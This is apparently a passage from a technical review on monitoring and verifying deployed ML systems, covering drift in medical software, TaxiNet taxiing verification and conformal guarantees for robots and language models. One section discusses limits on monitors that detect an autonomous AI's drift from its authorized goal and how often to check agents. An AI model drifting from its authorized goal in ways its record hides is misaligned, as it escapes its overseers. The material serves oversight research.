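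The results varied more on small batches. With 50 patients from another hospital in a heart disease dataset, D3M detected the decline 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. A simple classifier trained to tell old data from new detected it 98% of the time.

The theory assumes that the correct label for a given patient does not change. Any rise in the deployed model's error is then a rise in its disagreement with the true rule, so monitoring disagreement makes sense. But rising disagreement with another model doesn't imply rising error, because the deployed model may be right when the two disagree. Nguyen and colleagues try to rule this out by requiring disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is a limit on the total variation distance between the old and new patients and ε is the deployed model's error on the old ones. But a shift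 within that limit can't raise the probability of disagreement by more than κ, so no shift can satisfy the condition if the model makes any errors on the old patients. The theorem therefore doesn't show that rising disagreement means rising error.

They also prove that their method can fail no matter how much data is available. If plausible models disagree more on the old patients than on the new ones, the chance of detecting a harmful shift is at most about the false-alarm rate. A more accurate original model makes this failure less likely.

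### Records that can't rule out drift

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit for autonomous AI systems. They define drift as a system's departure from its authorized goal, and consider monitors that read only the system's internal record of all its inputs, outputs and logs. If two possible situations produce the same record but drift has occurred in only one, no such monitor can be right in both.

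The proof uses the same argument that ruled out estimating λ from a hospital's unlabeled records, which is that identical records lead to identical answers. Adding monitors does not help if they all read the same record. In an example from Li and colleagues, a citation in a paper looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so only a literature search can show whether it does.

For medical software, outcome labels can supply information missing from the record. More generally, Li and colleagues show that extra information is enough to determine whether drift has occurred if and only if no two possible situations have the same record and the same extra information but differ in whether drift has occurred.

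The theorem rules out a monitor that is always right, but it does not rule out useful statistical monitoring under assumptions. If a hospital can justify assuming that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed, unlabeled data can show that its patient mix has shifted toward cases the software handles poorly. Zhang and colleagues point out that existing label-free methods with false-alarm guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which is difficult to check. Drift can also damage calibration.

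### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Medical software is meant to change what happens to patients, so its use can alter the outcome labels used to measure its error. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this effect performative prediction. They define a model's risk as its expected loss over the data distribution that its deployment helps to create.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The software flags 120 patients, including 60 of those 100. Before release, when nobody acted on its predictions, it had 60 false alarms and 40 missed cases, an error rate of 10%. In use, staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 60 from deteriorating. Those 40 patients now count as false alarms, so there are 100 false alarms and 40 missed cases. The error rate is 14%, and the share of correct alerts has fallen from 50% to 17%. With a tolerance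 of 3.5 points, the sequential test would eventually give an alarm because the risk, as the test defines it, has risen, even though the software is as good as before and patients are better off.

Labels that depend on treatment can instead make the recorded error rate too low. If staff prescribe antibiotics for 40 of the 60 false alarms, and the hospital's records count those prescriptions as evidence of infection, the recorded error rate falls to 6%, assuming that treatment prevents none of the other cases. This drop could hide a real decline in the model's performance.

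Retraining on such records can do harm because the 40 patients whom treatment saved look like patients who were never at risk, so a new model may stop flagging people like them. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the model's effect on the data is weak enough and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. A stable model is the best one for the data that result from its own use, but it may not be the best one for patients.

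A hospital can separate a change in the software's error from the effect of staff acting on its predictions by hiding the output for a small random group of patients and scoring the predictions only on them. Those patients lose any benefit of the alerts, so this is hard to justify once the software is known to help. The hospital could instead measure the baseline after release, with staff already acting on the predictions. Later accuracy can then be compared fairly with the baseline only while staff respond in the same way. If they grow tired of alerts and ignore more of them, the recorded accuracy may rise.

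### Random switches and limited reviewers

Even with good labels, the number of charts that experts can review limits how quickly a hospital notices a decline. A simple model treats drift as a Markov process, in which the chance of a change depends only on the present state. In this model, the retinal software is either in a good state, with a 5% error rate, or in a bad one, with a 20% error rate. Each week in the good state, it has a 2% chance of turning bad, so a good period lasts 50 weeks on average. It then stays bad until reviewers detect the change and the maker repairs it.

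If detection takes D weeks and repair is immediate, the software spends D/(50 + D) of its time in the bad regime. The restarted test needs about 325 reviewed charts, which gives the following results.

| Charts reviewed per week | Weeks to detect | Time in the bad regime | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13 | 21% | 8.1% |
| 65 | 5 | 9% | 6.4% |
| 325 | 1 | 2% | 5.3% |

The first extra reviewers help most. But if the hospital splits its 65 weekly chart reviews equally among five programs, each program gets 13, a rise in error takes 25 weeks to detect, and each program spends a third of its time with raised error. The hospital would do better to give more reviews to the programs whose failures are more likely or more dangerous.

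Some periods of high error also end without repair, such as those caused by a flu season. If such a period has a one-in-eight chance of ending each week, only about 18% last longer than 13 weeks. A hospital that reviews 25 charts a week, and so needs about 13 weeks to detect the rise, would miss most of these periods.

Li and colleagues use a similar model to decide how often someone should check an AI agent. If each step stays correct with probability at least p, and a stretch between checks should be entirely correct with probability at least τ, the longest stretch is ln τ / ln p steps, rounded down. With p = 95% and τ = 50%, this is 13 steps, so a task of 100 steps needs eight checks. If each check corrects 99% of the errors that reach it, the chance that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. If each corrects only 80%, the limit rises to 56%, so the reliability of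 the reviewers has to be measured too.

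## An aircraft that steers by camera: from perception error to the chance of leaving the taxiway

When a program misreads one retinal photograph, the next patient's photograph is unaffected. In a vehicle that steers by camera, however, a wrong estimate of position causes a wrong turn, which changes where the next picture is taken. Mistakes therefore build on one another, and the error rate per picture is not enough to work out how often the vehicle leaves the road.

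Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did the rest of the calculation for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses an image from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the center line, in meters, and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller steers by these estimates. Boeing asked for two safety properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 meters from the line, because it would then be off the taxiway, and it must never turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to maneuver.

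### From a table of errors to probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network errs, because nobody can write a formula for everything a camera might see on a taxiway. They divided the distance from the centerline into five bands, each 3.2 meters wide (far left, left, center, right and far right), and the heading into three (left, straight and right). They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures for which the true position was known. The heading results were as follows.

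| True heading | Pictures | Classified as straight | Classified as left | Classified as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 2,101 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Engineers call this table of counts a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by its row total gives an estimated probability. For an aircraft that is heading straight, the chance that TaxiNet classifies its heading correctly is 4,748/7,035, or 67.5%. A second matrix covers distance from the center line. When the aircraft is on the line, TaxiNet has an 84.2% chance of placing it there, a 14.8% chance of placing it to the right and a 1.0% chance of placing it to the left.

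### The Markov chain

These probabilities go into a Markov chain, a Markov process that goes between a finite list of states one move at a time. Here a state is a distance band paired with a heading. Each move has three steps.

1. The model draws an estimated distance and an estimated heading at random, using the row of each matrix that matches the true state.
2. The controller applies a fixed rule to the estimates and goes straight on, turns left or turns right. If the estimates are "center" and "left", for example, it turns right.
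3. The aircraft moves. A right turn from a straight heading takes it one band to the right and leaves it pointing right. Going straight on while pointing right takes it one band further.

An aircraft that moves outward from the far right or far left band is off the taxiway. One that turns right while pointing right, or left while pointing left, has turned too far. Both are error states, and the model stops when it reaches either one.

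Suppose the aircraft starts on the center line, heading straight. It wrongly turns right if TaxiNet classifies it as centered and pointing left, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256, or as left of the line and not pointing right, which has probability 0.010 × 0.979, or about 0.010. The total probability of a wrong right turn is 26.6%. Multiplying probabilities from the two matrices assumes that distance errors and heading errors are independent, a simplification that Păsăreanu and colleagues made to keep the model small.

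The quickest way off the taxiway takes three such mistakes in a row.

| Move | True state before the move | Wrong action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Center, heading straight | Turns right | 26.6% |
| 2 | Right, pointing right | Goes straight on | 19.9% |
| 3 | Far right, pointing right | Goes straight on | 17.2% |

The product is 0.91%. The same three mistakes on the left side add less than 0.01 percentage points, because TaxiNet seldom classifies a straight heading as a right one and classifies a left heading correctly 95.7% of the time. Nearly all the risk in the first three moves is therefore on the right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the asymmetry.

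The number of possible routes grows quickly with the length of the trip. A probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the routes that reach an error state. One such program, PRISM, took less than a tenth of a second for a trip of 29 moves.

### A check on each picture

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check that rejects pictures on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. In a separate set of 5,554 pictures, they looked for patterns in the network's internal values that occurred only when an estimate was off by more than 1 meter or 5 degrees. One pattern, made of eight conditions, matched 755 pictures, and TaxiNet's error exceeded at least one of those limits on all of them.

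On the main set, 9,125 of the 11,108 pictures (82.1%) passed the check. When a picture fails, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it goes to a safe state. The table compares the chain with and without the check. The last two rows cover three moves from the center line and follow from the published transition probabilities.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
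| Heading classified correctly | 70% | 76% |
| Distance band classified correctly | 62% | 66% |
| Chance of leaving the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Chance of turning too far | 1.7% | 0.76% |

Raising accuracy by a few points cuts the risk of leaving the taxiway by more than half, because the aircraft leaves only after several mistakes in a row and the check makes each one less likely. The risk still grows with each additional move.

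### Intervals around the result

The probabilities in the chain are estimated from a finite number of pictures, so the chance of failure is also an estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured this uncertainty with FACT, a program that uses the counts in the matrices to calculate a confidence interval for the chance of reaching an error state. They ran it at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and the check made the intervals narrower. FACT takes much more computation than the model checking, and it did not finish within two hours for more than three moves.

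An ordinary large-sample calculation from the same counts gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.8% to 1.0% for the 0.91% chance of leaving the taxiway, and about 0.3% to 0.5% for the 0.40% chance with the check. FACT is more cautious because it requires the intervals for all the transition probabilities to hold at once.

They could finish the computation only by dropping every transition that had never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never classified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 pictures, but this shows only that the probability of such an error is below about 0.14%. In the one case small enough to compute with and without these transitions, dropping them made very little difference.

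The intervals cover only sampling error. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a fixed distribution of pictures, with the test pictures drawn independently from it. Testing on more pictures of the same kind would narrow the intervals, but the estimate might still be wrong after sunset.

### One chain for each kind of light

Boeing's pictures included both bright and dark conditions, which Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated into two sets in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the line and heading straight, the most common mistake was to classify it as pointing left. This happened 44 times in the bright pictures, against 964 correct answers, and 621 times in the dark ones, against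 499 correct answers.

Each kind of light has its own Markov chain, with one matrix for distance and heading together. A scenario is one kind of light for a fixed number of moves, here 20. The summary of a scenario gives, for each starting state, the chance of failure during the scenario (the vector b) and the chance of finishing in each safe state (the matrix A).

Two scenarios in a row then have the summary

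A = A₁A₂  and  b = b₁ + A₁b₂

In words, the aircraft either fails in the first scenario, or survives it in some state and fails from that state in the second. Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds and had to be done only once. After that, analysing any sequence of scenarios takes almost no time, whereas running PRISM directly on 64 bright scenarios in a row took eight minutes.

The next table gives the chance, in two scenarios, that the aircraft fails by leaving the taxiway or turning too far. We assume at least a 90% chance that it starts on the line and heading straight, and the worst possible start otherwise.

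| Light | Chance of failure over 40 moves |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model, which the 2023 method would produce, overestimates the danger of a bright taxiway tenfold and greatly underestimates the danger of a dark one. A taxiway that starts dark and turns bright is more dangerous than one that starts bright and turns dark, probably because the aircraft enters the bright stretch already off course.

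These chances of failure come from a crude model of an aircraft, and Watson and colleagues advise caution in interpreting them. They also treat the counts as exact probabilities, so their results have no confidence intervals.

### Bounding the error when the order is unknown

An airport operator may not know when the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore looked for a bound that holds for every order of scenarios. It requires a condition on the aircraft's position that each scenario preserves. If the condition holds at the start of a scenario, then the chance of failure during it is at most ε, and if the aircraft survives, the condition holds again at the end. After k scenarios the chance of failure is then at most

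1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

because the aircraft survives each scenario with probability at least 1 − ε, given that it survived the earlier ones.

A small example of theirs has two safe states, which could stand for being near the edge and being near the line.

| Start | Ends near the edge | Ends near the line | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the edge | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Near the line | 20% | 70% | 10% |

The condition is that neither state has a probability above 70%. The worst start it allows is 70% near the edge and 30% near the line, which gives a chance of failure of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 17%. (The paper gives 15%, which is too low for this start.) Of all aircraft, 48% survive and finish near the edge and 35% survive and finish near the line, so 58% of the survivors are near the edge and 42% are near the line, and the condition still holds. If the start is instead 30% near the edge and 70% near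 the line, 37% of the survivors finish near the edge and 63% near the line. Every start between these two gives a split between these results, so the condition holds among the survivors for every start it allows.

The condition therefore holds again for the next run, and ε is 17%. For two runs of the scenario, the bound on the chance of leaving the taxiway is 1 − 0.83², or 31.1%, and the exact chance from the worst start is 30.1%. For ten runs, the bound is 84% and the exact chance is 80%.

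Now add a second scenario with poor light, in which the aircraft fails more often.

| Start | Ends near the edge | Ends near the line | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the edge | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Near the line | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The same condition also holds after this scenario, since the survivors split 60% to 40% from one extreme start and 47% to 53% from the other. The worst chance of failure is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 27%, so ε has to rise to 27% to cover both scenarios, and the bound for two scenarios in any order is 1 − 0.73², or 46.7%. From the 70/30 start, the exact chance of failure is 30.1% for good light twice, 38.4% for good then poor, 38.7% for poor then good, and 46.0% for poor light twice. The bound is therefore close to the exact chance for poor light twice but far above the chance for good light twice.

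For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues searched for a suitable condition with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true. They tried the condition that the chance of failure in the next scenario is at most ε, whichever scenario comes next. With ε = 30.6%, if the condition held before one scenario, it held again before the next. The resulting bound on the chance of failure is 52% for two scenarios and 97% for ten, from which an operator can learn almost nothing except that long trips in the dark are out of the question. In bright light alone, the condition worked with ε = 1%, and the bound for ten scenarios, or 200 moves, is 9.6%.

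The rule doesn't require a probability of switching from one kind of light to the other, unlike the model of hospital software that drifts at random between a good and a bad state. Without that probability, the bound has to allow for permanent darkness.

The second case was a simulated race car that steers by a laser scanner, with left turns, right turns and straights as the scenarios. If the track can contain all three, ε is 74%. Without left turns it falls to 13%, and on straights alone it is zero, so in the model the car can drive any number of straights without failing. The method is perhaps most useful for comparisons like this, which show which conditions to remove from the operational design domain.

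### Conditions that nobody listed

Someone has to draw up the list of scenarios and collect pictures for each. The any-order bound does not cover fog, snow or a low sun, because they differ from both the bright and the dark set. Light also changes continuously, and Watson and colleagues leave that case to future work.

One approach is to test whether an existing model still fits a new place. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses an interval Markov model, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Each range is an exact binomial confidence interval, and the model checker uses the worst value within it. If the true probabilities in the new place lie inside the ranges, the old guarantee still holds there.

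To judge whether the probabilities in the new place fall inside the ranges, the method starts by treating all probabilities as equally plausible. It then updates that assumption with counts from the new place and calculates what share of the plausible values falls inside the ranges.

They tried this on a simulated agent that walks towards a target while measuring the target's position with some noise. In four environments like the original one, the calculated confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a large constant error added to the measurements, the calculated confidence was zero, and the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

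The separation is clean, but Peper and colleagues left out milder shifts, where errors were smaller, because they could not determine whether those environments were really outside the model. Their overall score is the median over all states, so up to half of the states could fit worse than the score indicates. Their theorem, by contrast, is about the most conservative version of the method. The test also needs data from the new place before the system is used there.

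Scarbro and Mangal (2026) instead build the uncertainty into the controller in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They first distinguish two kinds of shift. One happens when engineers change the controller, which changes how much time the aircraft spends in each position. This doesn't affect a confusion matrix, because each row concerns one true position, but it can affect a conformal prediction set, whose guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) can have this problem because it uses such sets to restrict what a taxiing aircraft may do. The other kind, which Scarbro and Mangal call deployment shift, changes the rows of the confusion matrix, for example when night falls.

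Scarbro and Mangal give every entry in the matrix a confidence interval and let its true value change within that interval at every step. Their system keeps a range of probabilities for where the aircraft might be and blocks any action that is not safe enough across the whole range. Suppose the chance that the aircraft is in position 1, and not in position 2, is between 40% and 60%. An observation then arrives that has a 70% to 90% chance in position 1 and a 20% to 40% chance in position 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible chance of position 1 is now

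0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

and the highest, by the same formula with the other extremes, is 87%. An action that is safe only in position 1 would pass if the required chance of safety were 50%, but not if it were 60%.

The guarantee holds as long as the true probabilities stay inside the intervals, so it covers small shifts in deployment. Intervals computed from bright pictures would not contain the probabilities for dark ones, where accuracy is 37 points lower. The exact method was too slow for the largest of the four test problems, and the faster version has no guarantee.

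### Mistakes that last

In all these chains, the error at each move is independent of earlier errors, given the true state. In practice, errors on successive pictures are correlated, as they were in Daedalean's landing system. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for automated driving, explains that errors caused by rain may be independent from one picture to the next, while errors caused by a reflective surface on an oncoming car last as long as the surface is in view.

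A rough calculation for TaxiNet shows how much this matters. Suppose that one in ten mistaken right turns has a lasting cause, such as glare on wet tarmac, which also produces the next two mistakes. The chance of leaving the taxiway in three moves becomes 0.1 × 26.6% + 0.9 × 0.91%, or about 3.5%, which is nearly four times the figure from the chain, even though the confusion matrix is the same.

The run-time check also assumes that failures are independent. If they are, ten failures in a row happen about once in 30 million tries. In fog the system would stop far more often than that, though this error is at least on the safe side.

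Driving simulations support the concern. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the share of trips without a collision rose until the detection rate reached about 75%, then stayed flat. Even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough. For robots, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) allows for lasting errors by stating its guarantee over many environments and contexts together.

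Scarbro and Mangal's intervals allow for some persistence in errors, because the error probabilities may stay at their worst values for the whole trip. The intervals would still not cover glare that makes a mistake almost certain.

### Positions that are too coarse

An aircraft 1.7 meters left of the line and one 4.7 meters left are in the same band, so the chain gives them the same chance of a mistake. Their true chances probably differ. The band's average error rate is correct only for aircraft spread across the band as they were in the test pictures.

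Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address this by widening each interval twice. They first compute an exact binomial interval for each band, wide enough that all the intervals hold at once with the chosen confidence. Then they fit a smooth curve of detection rate against position and widen each interval by the amount the curve varies within the band. If the true detection rate varies within each band no more than the curve does, then with that confidence the true chance of a safe trip lies within the range that the model checker returns.

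The method was tested on automatic emergency braking in a driving simulator, with an object detector and 181,000 pictures. The car started 50 meters from an obstacle at 20 meters per second and crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so the true chance of a safe stop was about 34%. Models that used single estimated probabilities never produced a range containing the true value, at any band width. Models with binomial intervals but without the second widening did so only when the bands were narrow. The full method always did, although its ranges were wide when the bands were wide.

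Narrower bands leave fewer pictures in each, which makes the estimated error rates less precise. TaxiNet's far right band had 629 pictures, enough to estimate the 24% chance of classifying the aircraft as centered to within about 3 points. With a third as many, the margin would be nearly 6 points. Cell size can also determine whether verification succeeds. For Peper and colleagues' walking agent, the guaranteed chance of success rose from 3.6% with cells one unit wide to 70% with cells of 0.75 units and 99.98% with cells of half a unit.

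Other researchers avoid the bands. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes a limit on how wrong the estimated distance and heading can be. It then computes, for continuous positions, the starting points from which a taxiing aircraft stays within 10 meters of the line even if every error is the worst one allowed. The result therefore also covers persistent errors. But the method gives a safe region, not a probability, and the guarantee no longer holds if even one error exceeds the limit. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also works with continuous position and heading, but replaces the real surroundings with a learned model that includes randomness.

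The network itself can also be verified if another network supplies the pictures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a taxiing controller joined to a network that generates runway pictures, so the combined system has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance and heading, and two numbers that vary the picture. Verification programs have to prove that the steering output stays close to that of a simple linear formula. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can produce for the given inputs, but a real camera can also record others.

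## Language models and robots that ask for help: error targets for open-ended answers

TaxiNet outputs two numbers, and engineers can measure the error in each. A language model can answer a request in countless ways, so nobody can check every possible answer to decide which belong in a prediction set. Some researchers reduce the problem to a short list of options and have a person settle the doubtful cases. Others delete the doubtful parts of a text until the rest meets an error target.

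### A robot that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the short list to robots that follow written instructions. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The paper's method, KnowNo, has four steps.

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
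2. The model picks a letter, and the software records the probability it gives to each of the five.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from split conformal prediction on 400 example scenarios in which someone marked the right option. Ren and colleagues used the Beta distribution of coverage to lower the allowed miss rate until they were 99% sure that the threshold from this one calibration set would reach the target coverage. With 400 examples, they had to aim for about 89% coverage to be 99% sure of getting at least 85%.

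If the person always chooses correctly, the plan fails only when the right option is missing from the set, so a guarantee on coverage is also a guarantee on the plan's success rate.

### One score for a whole task

A per-step guarantee isn't enough for a task with several steps. If each step has an 85% chance of covering the right option and misses are independent, a three-step task succeeds only 61% of the time. The steps also aren't exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

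Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case. They score each calibration task by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, so a task with probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 scores 0.4. They set one threshold from these scores and use it at every step. If the lowest probability in a task reaches the threshold, they all do. With an 85% target, the sets therefore contain the right option at every step in at least 85% of new tasks.

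The calibration tasks cover only situations where every earlier step was right. A robot in use can take a wrong step, but the task already counts as a failure the first time a set misses the right option. Until then the robot has taken the right step every time, alone or with help, so its situation still matches the calibration tasks.

| Test on real robots | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help | Right plan without help |
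|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks | 41% |
| Kitchen tasks, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 62% |

The success rates are close to the targets, although the food test had only 50 trials, so chance alone would move a rate by about six points. To reach them, the robot asks for help in nearly every sorting task. A simpler rule adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a set level. With this rule tuned to the same success rate in simulation, the robot asked for help in 72% of steps and in every task.

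In the kitchen the robot completed 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target, even though 87% of the plans were right. The guarantee covers the plan, and assumes that the description of the scene is correct and that the robot can do what it plans. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The plans still succeeded 87% of the time, but the planner asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. A worse model leads to more requests for help rather than more failures, just as a worse forecast leads to wider intervals.

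The sorting experiment simulated one person, who likes eggs and fruit and dislikes donuts and candy. A user with the opposite tastes could give the same instruction and mean something else. This is concept shift, and the 75% guarantee would no longer hold. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration data with its own user. They labeled 400 multi-step tasks in about four hours.

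### Controlling an average loss

Scoring a long answer as simply right or wrong is crude. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the conformal guarantee to any loss that has a maximum and never rises as the method becomes more cautious. One example is the share of a growth's pixels that a program misses in a medical image. A more cautious program marks more pixels, which can't increase the share it misses.

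Let L̂ be the average loss on n calibration cases at some level of caution, B the largest possible loss and α the target. The method uses the least cautious level at which

(n × L̂ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 examples, a loss of at most 1 and a 10% target, the calibration loss L̂ must be at most 9.82%, because 500 × L̂ + 1 can be at most 50.1. The limit is 8.2% with 50 examples and zero with nine. The formula includes B because the new case's loss is unknown and could be as large as B.

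The proof starts with a hypothetical method that also uses the new case's loss, and sets the least cautious level at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. This level depends on which n + 1 cases there are, not on their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at that level equals the average, which is at most α. The real method counts the new loss as B, so its level is at least as cautious, and more caution can't raise the loss.

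For a right-or-wrong loss, the method is the same as split conformal prediction. On images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the program missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average, and this varied by about one point between random splits of the data.

The obvious loss for a text, the share of its claims that are false, breaks the rule that more caution must never increase the loss. If one claim in four is false, the share is 25%, and deleting a true claim raises it to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with losses like this the method can miss its target by almost any amount. One fix is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at any more cautious level, which is valid but can remove a lot of text unnecessarily. A simpler fix is to count an answer as wrong if it contains any false claim, because deleting claims can never make a correct answer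 wrong.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, built a filter on this idea. They treat a text as a prediction set containing every possible truth compatible with it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is compatible with more possible truths than a sentence that names the farm, just as a wide interval contains more numbers than a narrow one. Deleting claims widens the set, and the text is correct exactly when the set contains the truth.

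In their version, GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into claims. It writes five more answers, and a claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it. The filter deletes the claims with low scores, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new text. The guarantee assumes that this last step adds no new claims.

To set the threshold, Mohri and Hashimoto find the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each calibration answer, since removing every false claim requires removing that one. They rank these scores and take the k-th smallest, as for the bus journeys. The probability that a new answer keeps no false claim is at least 1 − α, and an answer with no claims left counts as correct.

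They tested 50 questions of each of three kinds and checked the claims by hand. The figures below are approximate.

| Task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Questions from Google searches | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Math problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

One biography shrank to the subject's years of birth and death and the fact that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia. With only 25 calibration questions, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits.

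Deleting individual claims damages an answer when later claims depend on them, as in a mathematical argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph of which steps rely on which, and takes those dependencies into account when deleting claims. The method kept nearly 80% of claims at 90% factuality and nearly 90% of claims at 85% factuality. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead draws whole answers from the model on the condition that their claims score above a calibrated threshold, and abstains if necessary. At the same factuality target, its answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially when claims depended on each other.

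### How much survives on newer models

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested claim filtering on GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI model, and on the older and small Llama 3.1 8B. The model searches Wikipedia up to three times, choosing its own follow-up searches, before it answers. A claim scores high if it resembles a passage that resembles the search query used to find it. The test used 60 questions from each of three collections, randomly split 100 times into one half for calibration and one half for testing. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Luna. An answer counts as supported if the passages back up every claim that remains after filtering.

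| Target | Claims kept, HotpotQA | Claims kept, TriviaQA | Claims kept, Natural Questions | Natural Questions answers not blank | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 80% | 93% | 98% | 63% | 79% | 78% |
| 85% | 74% | 83% | 47% | 63% | 82% |
| 90% | 62% | 70% | 36% | 51% | 85% |
| 95% | 24% | 43% | 11% | 17% | 89% |

At the 95% target, the filter leaves 83% of the Natural Questions answers blank, and only 89% of the rest are fully supported. The guarantee still holds because blank answers count as correct. The share of questions that get a fully supported answer falls from 65% without the filter to about 15% with it, and some of those remaining answers are missing claims.

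At the same target, Llama kept 12% of claims, about as many as GPT-6 Luna. This is probably because the scores come from a small separate program that measures how alike two texts are, and a sentence with the wrong date resembles the passage almost as much as one with the right date. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a larger language model didn't reliably give better scores. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did as well or better, with about a thirtieth of the computation that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, needs for a text of the same length.

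Researchers disagree about whether an empty answer counts as a success. Pan and colleagues would count a system as reliable when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and abstains or hands the task to a person. Chen and colleagues count an empty answer as a failure if the reference text contained the answer. An empty answer does little harm when a person is next to the robot and can step in, but a search tool that returns nothing five times out of six has failed, even if its factuality rate is high.

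### When the calibration data come from elsewhere

Chen and colleagues also deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and using it on claims written by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Factuality fell below the target, most clearly at high targets and on math problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but only by deleting most of the true claims, and they missed it when the researchers changed the model again.

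In another test, they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. When a quarter of the test claims were planted, calibrating on data with a tenth planted left factuality far below the target. Calibrating on data with a quarter or a half planted restored it, but many more answers were blank. Developers who expect such errors therefore have to guess how common they will be, and the guarantee fails if they guess too low.

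The calibration can fail even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favors its most likely answer. Operators often adjust both settings.

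Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to 1. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and a wrong one 70%, they become 16% and 84%. A threshold of 20%, calibrated at a temperature of 1, would keep the right answer before the change and drop it afterwards.

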